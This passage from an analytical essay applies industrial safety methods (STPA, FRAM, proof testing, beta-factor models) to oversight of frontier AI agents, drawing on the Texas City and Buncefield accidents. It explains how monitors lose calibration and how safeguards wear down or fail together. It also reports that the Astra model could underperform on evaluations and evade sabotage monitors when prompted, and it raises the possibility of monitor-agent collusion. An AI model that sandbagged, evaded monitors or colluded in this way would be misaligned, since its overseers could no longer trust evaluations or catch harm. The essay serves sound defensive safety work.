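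SC-6b requires the company to notice when oversight is too slow, and then to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. Few companies will like this, since speed is a large part of the agent's value. The alternative is faster oversight. OpenAI needed roughly 18 minutes in September, and whether that is short enough depends on what the agent can do in that time.

To protect the evaluations, a separate constraint, SC-7a, requires the company to set up and maintain its safety criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system it is evaluating. SC-7b requires the company to detect any influence the system has had on them and to stop using the affected material until it has a replacement from an independent source.

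Developers will find SC-7a difficult to follow to the letter when agents write much of their code. It is also unclear whether SC-7a allows an older model to write the tests for its successor. The older model is a different system, but it may share its successor's blind spots, which would make the tests less independent than they appear.

### STECA: duties without a named owner

Fleming (2015) wrote *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* for aerospace engineers, whose usual hazard analysis tools work best late in a project, when the design is detailed. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a much earlier document, the concept of operations, which describes who will control what and how they will know what is happening. AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from published safety frameworks, risk reports, model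 documentation and current law.

They turned it into a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, an action, the thing controlled and a feedback channel. They then checked whether each relationship was complete, whether someone was responsible for each safety duty, and whether the controllers' roles fitted together. Where the sources lacked information, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

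This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published record is fairly detailed about technical safeguards, where most of the open questions are about whether a measure is fast enough or has enough staff. It is much thinner about who is in charge. Four actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

- Deciding what the deployed model may access, and reviewing that decision as its access grows.
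- Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the quarterly summaries that California's Senate Bill 53 requires.
- Pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere, when confidence in it falls.
- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

There is a similar gap behind the technical safeguards. Sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automated security tests enforce a policy, but the sources do not identify who writes it. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, and as far as the public record shows, no one is responsible for checking the combined effect of many small exceptions to the policy.

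The study also found that a senior safety officer may widen deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Its claim that nobody has a matching power to narrow deployment is a little too strong, because its own table gives the same officer authority over scaling decisions, which include restricting the scope of deployment. However, no named person has the power to pull back a model that is already in use. This is a serious omission, because people would have to work out in an emergency who may decide.

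Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned a duty internally even if its published documents don't say who is responsible. They also compared the requirements with operational research, press investigations and whistleblower accounts, and judged each requirement met, violated or unknown. They do not report how many requirements fell into each group, so the STECA results are mainly evidence about what companies disclose.

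### FRAM: how sound safeguards wear down

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes instead that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) argues that people constantly adapt their work because time and information are limited. These adaptations usually help, but occasionally several small variations coincide and reinforce one another, with an effect far out of proportion to any one of them.

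Analysts using FRAM describe the functions that make up an activity, how each one varies, and how the variations might combine. They then recommend ways to monitor and manage the variation. They are supposed to study work as people actually do it, which often differs from what managers imagine.

Carlucci and colleagues describe four everyday functions: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, tests and reviewers decide whether to accept it, and monitors watch the agent. Two background functions supply the infrastructure and set the policies. The policy function affects all four everyday functions at once, which is how gradual erosion can begin:

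1. A restriction slows down useful work, so staff grant an exception. Further exceptions follow.
2. Analysts grow tired of false alarms and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem.
3. Agents write more and more code, but the review rules and the number of reviewers stay the same, so each change gets less attention.
4. The company upgrades the model, and nobody updates the standing instructions that limit it.
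5. A problem that one of these safeguards would once have caught now gets past all of them.

Each decision is reasonable at the time. The trouble is that all of them respond to the same pressures (productivity, tiredness with alerts and growing trust in the agent), so they weaken the safeguards together. A small calculation gives an idea of the effect. Say that four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and that their misses are independent. All four miss only one dangerous change in 10,000. If each safeguard's miss rate rises to 30%, the combined rate is

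$$0.3^4 = 0.0081,$$

or 81 in 10,000. Every safeguard still catches most dangerous changes, yet 81 times as many get through. Safeguards that tend to fail together would do worse.

The study describes three other patterns. A model upgrade can immediately leave a company with monitors matched to the old model. Agents can also fill the codebase with their own code and tests, which later agents and reviewers treat as normal. A company can breach SC-7a this way without anyone intending it. Finally, reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the two match and never form their own view of the code.

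All of these patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur at a frontier developer. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they analysed work as imagined, although FRAM is meant for observed work. Only the developers have the records that could show whether the patterns occur. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

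The method also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs. The analysis would not cover an agent that deliberately worked around its monitors, and such an agent could exploit every exception in the list above.

### Why evaluations need operational assurance

Most of these hazards would not appear in a better capability evaluation. A model's score stays the same when the company deletes half its monitoring rules or doubles the workload of its reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should combine evaluations with hazard analysis of the whole system and with operational assurance. They suggest several things to measure:

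- the share of agent activity that monitors cover;
- the time between an alert and an intervention;
- the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity;
- the quality of a sample of reviews;
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules.

Some of these figures would help an attacker, so one proposal is for companies to publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

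Operational assurance also depends on capability evaluations. A company needs an estimate of what a model can do to tell whether its safeguards match the model, as SC-4a requires. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes how STPA can help developers decide which abilities to test and where to set capability thresholds. The test results then improve the company's understanding of the model.

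Mylius also explains how to turn an STPA into a safety case. The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy in a certain setting, rests on claims that the company has prevented each unacceptable loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, then commands, then the scenarios in which a command could be unsafe. The claims about scenarios rest on evidence that a particular measure deals with each one.

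For the late shutdown, the claim would be that staff can stop the agent before serious harm occurs. A warning stuck in a queue is a defeater for that claim, and response times from drills could be evidence against the defeater. If the company changes its alert system, it can follow the links upwards to see which claims it must recheck.

Mylius says that other systematic methods might find the same causes as STPA, and recommends that developers begin with a small trial. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that would probably have allowed the company to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had come earlier. That is encouraging, although important defects are easier to recognise once the incidents have happened.

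### No ranking and much judgement

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately do not rank the 50 gaps, eight hazards and 35 types of scenario, because they have no data on how often the problems occur or how much harm would follow. A ranking based on public documents would have looked more precise than it was. Without one, however, a developer cannot use the study to decide where to start, or to judge whether a missing policy owner is more dangerous than a slow alert.

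The results also depend on the analysts. The authors accept that other people could draw the system's boundary elsewhere or find different hazards in the same documents. For example, their table links the late shutdown to H-4 but not to H-6, even though H-6, the hazard about slow oversight, seems the more obvious connection. They also warn that using a language model to suggest scenarios may have influenced which ones they considered.

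Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that earlier work had found some such methods used in healthcare to have low reliability. This gives only indirect reason for caution about STPA, because they compared two other methods. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applied STPA to a form of radiotherapy, lists three drawbacks: STPA is unfamiliar, can take a lot of time, and identifies hazards without assessing their risk.

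STPA also leaves open the largest decision, which is whether to train or deploy a more capable system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain that their version of the method is for reasoning about control once a system exists, and does not address that decision. They also leave systems with several AI agents for later work, and the control structure that Carlucci and colleagues drew has only one agent.

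### The case for fault trees and bow-ties

Safety engineers have older methods that can include probabilities. In a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work back through its causes, joining them with AND where they must occur together and OR where any one is enough. A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the right.

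Carlucci and colleagues set both aside because each traces harm to the failure of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a year of small exceptions lacks. They also rejected a fully quantitative model for modelling loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide the problem into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of how likely a model is to misbehave.

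*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that Leveson goes further and considers probability unknowable. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas gives an example of a misleading estimate. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

A defender of fault trees could reply that an entry in the tree does not have to be a broken part. It can just as well be "the alert waits in a queue" or "approval takes too long". The late shutdown fits into a tree quite easily. Take three invented figures: a classifier misses a dangerous action 10% of the time, the alert is late 10% of the time, and approval is late 15% of the time. If these are independent, the probability that a dangerous action gets through and staff respond too late is

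$$0.10 \times \left[1 - (0.90 \times 0.85)\right] \approx 2.4\%.$$

The numbers may be wrong, but they show where an improvement would help most. Halving the classifier's miss rate halves the total, while halving the delays in the alert queue lowers it by only about a fifth. A company also needs such an estimate to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A numerical estimate is also much easier to prove wrong than a list of hazards without numbers, as when two malfunctions were enough to discredit the estimate for the batteries.

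The evidence that STPA is better is also weaker than its supporters suggest. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They support this with presentations from their own workshops. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises a wider group of studies with more mixed results. Two comparisons for autonomous ships favoured STPA. A study of mobile robots rated it above bow-ties but recommended using both, and a study of automatic brakes found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods it tried, including STPA and FRAM.

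The two approaches are most useful at different stages. An analyst has to know about a cause before adding it to a fault tree, and STPA and FRAM are good ways to look for causes that nobody has considered. Once a company has found a specific scenario and collected data on it, a fault tree can help it estimate the risk and choose between safeguards. Gradual erosion can still make the tree's failure rates out of date, so the company has to keep measuring them.

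## Calibration: does the safeguard still match the model?

A safeguard is calibrated when its strength, settings and speed suit the current model and conditions. Even a good monitor that runs every day can become poorly calibrated if the model, the users or the amount of work changes while the monitor stays the same.

Statisticians use the word differently. In their sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A classifier can meet that standard and still be a poor safeguard. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless request, and $H$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. The developer should block the request whenever

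$$p > \frac{c}{c+H}.$$

If $H$ is nine times $c$, the classifier should block any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Suppose the developer then switches to a model that would give an attacker far more help, so that $H$ rises to 99 times $c$. The right threshold falls to 1%. The classifier's probabilities may be just as accurate as before, but at the old threshold it still lets through every request with a 1% to 10% chance of being harmful.

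### Strength, settings and speed

Constraint SC-4 requires a safeguard's strength to match the model's ability. A sandbox that contains a model with modest hacking skills may not contain one that can find unknown flaws. A model upgrade can make a safeguard too weak within a day, for example if staff get the new model before the company has finished testing it, as Carlucci and colleagues point out. New tools can have the same effect without any change to the weights. An agent that gains access to a customer database can do harm that the designers of its sandbox did not consider. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can save money by using a smaller model as the monitor, but may lose accuracy. If they keep the same small monitor through several upgrades, the gap in ability between the monitor and the main model will grow.

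Alert settings have to match current activity. When a new group of users arrives, such as security researchers who legitimately ask about attacks, a monitor tuned to earlier users produces many false alarms. Staff then raise the alert threshold or exempt the group, and may never check whether the exemption is still necessary.

Some of the settings depend on human judgment. Carlucci and colleagues list repeated exposure to alarms that turn out to be harmless as a cause of failure, since it gradually raises a reviewer's threshold for concern. A recent accident can make people too cautious, so that they shut down systems that are working normally. Each mistaken shutdown makes colleagues less willing to order or obey the next one, even if it is justified.

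The speed of a response has to match the speed of harm. SC-6 covers this, and it helps to split the response into three parts:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a company needs 15 minutes to detect a problem, ten to decide what to do and five to shut the agent down. The agent would need an hour to do serious damage, so the company has half an hour to spare. If the next model works three times as fast, it could do the same damage in 20 minutes, and the company's 30-minute response would be too late.

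The time needed to shut a system down is easy to leave out of the total response time. OpenAI's 18 minutes in September covers only the alert and the start of human review. A shutdown order may have to go through another team, and automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code. Carlucci and colleagues also note that a monitor's score can reach a code reviewer after the reviewer has accepted the change.

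Human reviewers are part of all three matches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how overseers fail to detect errors or to intervene effectively, and warns of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do it. It also distinguishes real-time oversight, which means correcting or stopping individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which means studying many tasks over days or weeks and adjusting the system. Someone who reads one alert after another cannot easily notice a change in the overall pattern, so a company that relies only on real-time review will probably miss a slow loss of calibration.

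### The gauge at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated for two years, and its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes many failures in maintenance, staffing and management. One of them was a level gauge that worked but was wrongly calibrated.

Workers were restarting a 52-metre-tall tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, which went against the written procedure. The gauge near the bottom measured the level using a hanging metal body that weighed less as the liquid rose around it. The reading depended on the liquid's density, so technicians had to calibrate the gauge for that density. The data sheet they needed dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held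 a different liquid. It was also in an engineer's office, where technicians did not normally see it.

Once the liquid covered the metal body, the gauge could not register any further rise. The liquid then became less dense as it heated, so the reading fell while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m. the display showed 2.4 metres, 78% of the gauge's range, but the real level was 48 metres. The operator thought a falling level was normal in a tower that was warming up.

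CSB tested the gauge afterwards and found that it functioned. Fully submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. The hot liquid in the tower was about 0.55 times as dense as water, which gives

$$\frac{0.55}{0.705} \approx 78\%,$$

the same figure that the operators had seen. Checking that the gauge had power and responded to changes would have revealed nothing. Someone had to compare its reading with the liquid actually in the tower. Technicians could have done so through a sight glass, a small window onto the liquid, but the glass had been too dirty to see through for years.

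A safety review had concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, citing this gauge and a separate high-level alarm, which did not sound that day either. Yet neither instrument was on the refinery's list of critical equipment, and CSB found no record of any work on the gauge in the previous five years.

The false reading also left the operators too little time to respond. At 11:16 a.m. the liquid was already 20 metres deep, and a correct reading would have given them almost two hours before the relief valves opened. Instead, they learned from a radio message that liquid was pouring out of a vent stack. They shut off the fuel to the furnace five seconds before the explosion and had no time to sound the emergency alarm.

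A monitor tuned to an earlier model can fail in much the same way. It still returns scores, but they are wrong for the model now in use. The AI developer has a harder job than an engineer who can look up the density of a liquid, because the developer has to estimate a new model's abilities from evaluations that may understate them.

### Proof tests

If an alarm never sounds, operators can't tell from its silence whether the plant is safe or the alarm is broken. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a dangerous failure as undetected if the system's own diagnostics do not reveal it. Engineers look for such failures with a proof test, a periodic check of whether a standby safeguard still works.

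The time between tests matters as much as the quality of the equipment. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and $T$ the time between tests. The chance of a failure in one interval is about $\lambda T$, and on average the failure happens halfway through, so the safeguard is out of action for the remaining half. Its average unavailability is therefore

$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

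HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives this formula for equipment that engineers can repair quickly and that faces a dangerous event no more than once a year.

If a safeguard silently fails at a rate of 0.02 a month and staff test it once a year, it is unavailable for about $0.02 \times 12 / 2 = 12\%$ of the time (the exact calculation gives 11%). If they test it monthly, it is unavailable for about 1% of the time. Monthly testing therefore raises the chance that the safeguard works when someone needs it from about 88% to 99%.

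Process engineers grade protective systems by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Each level allows a tenth of the failure probability of the level below it. The last column of the table applies the formula to the example safeguard.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure when needed | Longest time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 month |
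| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3 days |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 7 hours |

With yearly tests, the safeguard does not reach even level 1. Frequent testing alone is not enough to reach a level, because the standards also set requirements for how engineers design and build the system.

Two assumptions behind the formula fit AI badly. One is that dangerous events are rare. If a developer's monitor faces ten harmful sessions a day, some will get through on the first day after it fails. More frequent tests would shorten the outage but not prevent it. A monitor that is down for 1% of the year would miss 36 or 37 harmful sessions.

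The formula also assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate. But a model upgrade can put several safeguards out of calibration at once, and the developer chooses when it happens. Since these scheduled upgrades are the most likely cause of failure, developers should test after each one instead of waiting for the next monthly test. They should keep the regular tests to catch failures that don't follow a planned change.

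#### What a proof test can miss

Texas City also shows how a regular test can give false assurance. The vent stack rose from a drum with its own high-level alarm, which the refinery did list as critical. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing up its float with a metal rod. The alarm had failed because the float had a hole in it and had filled with liquid. Lifting the float by hand could show that the switch worked, but not whether the float would rise by itself. The manufacturer recommended testing the alarm by raising the liquid level instead.

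Engineers describe this weakness as incomplete coverage. Control Global's *SIS*, an article in the trade press, explains that the hidden failures a test cannot reveal are the ones that need attention. Let $c$ now stand for the share of failures that the regular test reveals, and let $L$ be the time until a full test or replacement deals with the rest. Then

$$U \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\,cT + (1-c)L\,\right].$$

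If a monthly test reveals 70% of failures and a full test is run once a year, unavailability at the same failure rate is 4.3% instead of 1%. Most of that comes from the 30% of failures that the monthly test misses. Running that test every day would only reduce unavailability to about 3.6%.

A partial test of an AI monitor might send it an old example and check that the score is high. A full test would place a harmless imitation of a dangerous session in normal traffic and measure how long a person takes to receive the alert and stop the agent. This tests the queue, the staffing and the shutdown command as well as the software. OpenAI says it is investing in automation that uses its own models to test its security boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. This could make tests very frequent, but their coverage would depend on which attacks the models simulate.

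HSE expects competent people to decide how often a plant tests its systems. They can draw on years of failure records for similar equipment. No comparable record exists for AI monitors, so a developer has to test often at first and collect its own failure data before it can justify testing less often.

### What a perfect score shows

Suppose testers run 300 harmful sessions past a monitor and it catches every one. The formula used earlier for a model's failed attempts gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about $3/300$, or 1%, at 95% confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 sessions without a miss.

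The result holds only for attempts like those the testers tried. If they wrote 30 versions of each of ten ideas, they may have learned much less than they would from 300 unrelated attempts, because a monitor that catches one version will probably catch the others. Real attackers will also concentrate on whatever seems to work.

Whether a true miss rate of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts without consequences has a 63% chance that at least one goes unnoticed, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. If staff close the account at the first alert, an attacker with one account will almost always lose it on the first attempt. The test of 300 sessions measures only detection, so a safety case that cites it also needs evidence about the response to alerts.

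The monitor's score applies to the model that produced the test sessions. A new model may carry out the same harmful task in different steps or explain itself differently, and the old score is then weak evidence of how the monitor will perform.

### More alerts than anyone can read

Detection is only half of an alert setting. The other half is the number of false alarms, and because harmful sessions are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. The figures in this example are invented:

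- The developer's systems handle a million sessions a day, of which ten are harmful.
- The monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions.
- It raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless ones.

Reviewers then receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real cases. Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 14 people. They will spend nearly all of that time confirming that nothing is wrong, and will probably become less alert as a result.

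The generic company in Carlucci and colleagues' study has people review only a few dozen cases a week, so it depends on a second program to discard most alerts first. If this program removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, people would see about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real. That is about 130 a week, which is still more than the company has people review. Overall detection would fall from 95% to about 86%. These figures assume the second program can distinguish cases that the monitor could not.

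Growth can ruin this balance without any change to the monitor. Let $d$ be the monitor's detection rate, $A$ the number of alerts a day and $R$ the number that reviewers can read. If they read alerts in no particular order, the share of harmful sessions that reaches a person is

$$d \times \min\left(1, \frac{R}{A}\right).$$

In the earlier example of the monitor without the second program, suppose reviewers receive 1,000 alerts a day, the most they can read. If use of the model triples, they receive about 3,000 and can read only a third, so the share of harmful sessions they see falls from about 95% to 32%. The monitor would still score 95% if tested alone.

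Managers can respond by hiring reviewers, sorting alerts by severity or raising the alert threshold. Raising the threshold is the cheapest option and brings the number of alerts back to normal, but the safeguard then misses more real cases. The Frontier Model Forum treats this trade-off between catching harmful activity and avoiding false alarms as a subject for further research. In the meantime, a developer that changes the threshold should at least measure detection again at the new setting.

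### Astra and the loss of monitorability

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning. It depends on the model being monitored, so a new model can make a monitor less effective even if the monitor itself has not changed.

OpenAI reported such a change when it released Astra in September 2026. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

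OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. The researchers found no evidence that it hid reasoning within ordinary text. OpenAI infers from this that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

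These results come mainly from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do when told to evade it, not how often it would try on its own. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, in which case the weaker monitor would have fewer violations to catch.

However, some of the evidence for better behaviour may depend on the monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The expected number of flags is

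$$\text{flags} = \text{tasks} \times \text{rate of misbehaviour} \times \text{rate of detection}.$$

The number of flags halves if the model misbehaves half as often, or if its behaviour stays the same and detection falls from 90% to 45%. Detection would have to fall a long way to explain the whole difference, and OpenAI's separate alignment tests suggest a real improvement. But where flags depend on readable reasoning, a lower count alone does not show that a model is safer.

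The finding about deliberate underperformance also affects capability evaluations. An inability argument depends on the assumption that the tests drew out everything the model can do. A developer could support that assumption by monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, but for Astra, such monitoring now provides weaker support. A monitor that has lost its calibration can therefore weaken a safety case's evidence about both safeguards and capabilities.

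OpenAI has added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This increases the share of activity that is monitored but does not restore the detection rate within that activity. The company accepts that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

Researchers had expected the problem. Gizmodo reports that in mid-2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without producing text. Some outside experts worry less about Astra than about later models, because they fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer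 read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### What developers publish about their tests

Developers disclose more about how they attack their safeguards than about how well the safeguards perform in daily use. The Frontier Model Forum describes the common methods: internal teams, outside specialists, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and exercises that pit attackers against defenders. Its members test safeguards individually to find specific faults, and together to find problems that appear only in combination. Many give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, which makes a good result more convincing.

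The Forum also warns that results depend on how closely the test resembles real use. It suggests that after release, developers track detection performance, trends in attacks and successful interventions. It gives no figures for these and does not say how often to repeat a test.

In 2025, Anthropic came closer to treating calibration as a condition of safety. According to the Forum, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 safeguards explained why the remaining risk was low enough and set ongoing operating requirements that the safeguards must meet to stay effective. Staff can then check after release whether the safeguards still meet those requirements.

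For Astra, OpenAI reports that it repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks with its latest tools. Repeating old attacks is a useful proof test with limited coverage, which the new attacks help to widen. Both kinds of attack concern misuse by people. On misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI is unusually open about the fall in monitorability, but its safety overview does not give the monitors' detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of alerts per reviewer.

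AISI requires that failed attacks come from capable, motivated attackers, which is a sensible standard for judging a test at the time it is run. A developer also has to show that the result still applies to the current model, alert setting and number of reviewers. Without those details, an outsider who knows that skilled people tried to beat a monitor still cannot estimate how many harmful sessions it would miss in an ordinary week.

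## Independence: would the safeguards fail together?

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A harmful request may have to get past refusal training, then a classifier, then a monitor and perhaps a human reviewer. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea.

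You can multiply safeguards' failure probabilities to get the chance that they all fail together, but only if they fail independently. In that case, three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. Dung and Mai calculate that ten such safeguards would all fail together one time in ten billion, whereas one much better safeguard might still fail one time in a hundred. But if all ten fail on exactly the same occasions, the chance of total failure is still one in ten, the same as with one of them alone.

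### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Let $E_1$ be the event that the classifier misses an attack and $E_2$ the event that the monitor misses it. The two are independent if

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1) = P(E_2),$$

which means that a miss by the classifier makes a miss by the monitor no more likely. When it does become more likely, the chance that both fail is higher than the product of the separate chances.

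Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. They attribute a share $\beta$ of each component's failures to a common cause and treat the rest as random, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. For $n$ layers that each fail with probability $q$, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

$$P \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)\,q\right]^n.$$

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables every layer at once, and the second is the probability that every layer fails for its own reasons. With three layers, $q = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the total is $0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107$. If the layers failed independently, it would be $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so a shared cause behind a tenth of each layer's failures makes total failure more than ten times as likely.

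| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if $\beta$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness would add almost no protection. Halving $\beta$ would reduce the three-layer figure to about 0.6%, so a developer with three layers should probably look for weaknesses they share before building another.

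The model makes the strong assumptions that the shared cause always disables every layer and that all layers have the same failure rate. A classifier, a sandbox and a human reviewer are unlikely to meet the second. Industrial engineers can estimate $\beta$ with a checklist in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, which scores a system's design, implementation and operation. But the checklist's questions reflect the equipment of its time and would be little help with two AI monitors. For AI, $\beta$ is therefore mainly useful for showing how much a small overlap matters.

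The model also treats failures as random, but attackers search for an approach that works. If they make 100 separate attempts, their chance of getting past three independent layers at least once is about 10%, or about 66% if $\beta$ is 10%. They can reuse any method that works.

### Which safeguards count as layers

Chemical engineers have a stricter procedure called layer of protection analysis. They take one accident scenario, estimate how often its initial cause occurs each year ($f_0$), and multiply by the failure probability of each layer that should stop it:

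$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_0 \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

A safeguard may enter this formula only if it meets four conditions:

- Specific: it can prevent this particular accident by itself.
- Independent: it still works after the initial cause has occurred and when the other layers have failed.
- Dependable: its failure probability is known and low, usually no more than one in ten.
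- Auditable: people can inspect it, test it and check the records.

A safeguard that fails any of the conditions may still be worth having, but it gets no credit in the calculation. This rule is deliberately crude, so that engineers can exclude every doubtful layer without working out exactly how dependent it is.

### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in southern England. The official investigation, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes two protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room and could set off three alarms at successively higher levels. A separate switch, set above all three alarm levels, was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically.

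The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The tank kept filling, but the displayed level stayed below all three alarm points, so the staff, who usually relied on the alarms, had no warning. The switch did not respond either. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

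The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. Five companies were later convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without the padlock, a routine proof test could disable the switch, because the lever could stay in the wrong position afterwards or drop into it.

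The tank had a gauge, three alarms, an automatic switch and an emergency stop button on the control screen. The alarms all depended on the gauge, so a stuck gauge could both cause an overfill and stop the alarms from sounding. Layer of protection analysis would not count the alarms as protection in that scenario. The stop button had never been connected, and some supervisors did not know this. Only the switch was independent of the gauge, but it was unreliable.

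The switch and the gauge were separate devices and failed in different ways, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's managers did not keep proper track of faults in either. Comparing the wiring diagrams alone would not have revealed these links. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, so the faults in each made the site more dependent on the other. Managers never examined the two problems together.

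The accident also damaged the layers meant to limit its consequences. Fire destroyed the seals in several retaining walls, which then leaked. Fuel drained from the site into a lagoon meant to supply water for firefighting, and the lagoon overflowed and flooded the fire system's pump house. Buncefield supports the conclusions of a later review of Texas City that overfill protection should be separate from everyday monitoring and should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm.

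### What AI safeguards have in common

To find common causes of failure, engineers look for similarities between the items that could fail. In *Common Cause Failures*, the reliability engineer Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed too. Typical coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures, location or maintenance staff, all of which AI safeguards can share.

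The most obvious shared weakness is the model itself. In the composite company that Carlucci and colleagues studied, the monitor is a frontier model similar to the agent it watches. Developers recognise a risk that the two could collude because of their shared architecture. Even without collusion, the monitor may accept a bad argument for the same reason the agent did. Models from different companies can also miss the same errors if they were trained on much of the same data.

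Human review is often less independent of automated safeguards than it appears. In the composite company, people see only the cases that automated filters pass on, and human code reviewers work from an AI reviewer's output. Carlucci and colleagues list this filtering as a separate hazard and would require that people can see important monitoring data before software selects or interprets it. Their rule SC-7a addresses a related problem by requiring evaluation tools to be independent of the system they evaluate.

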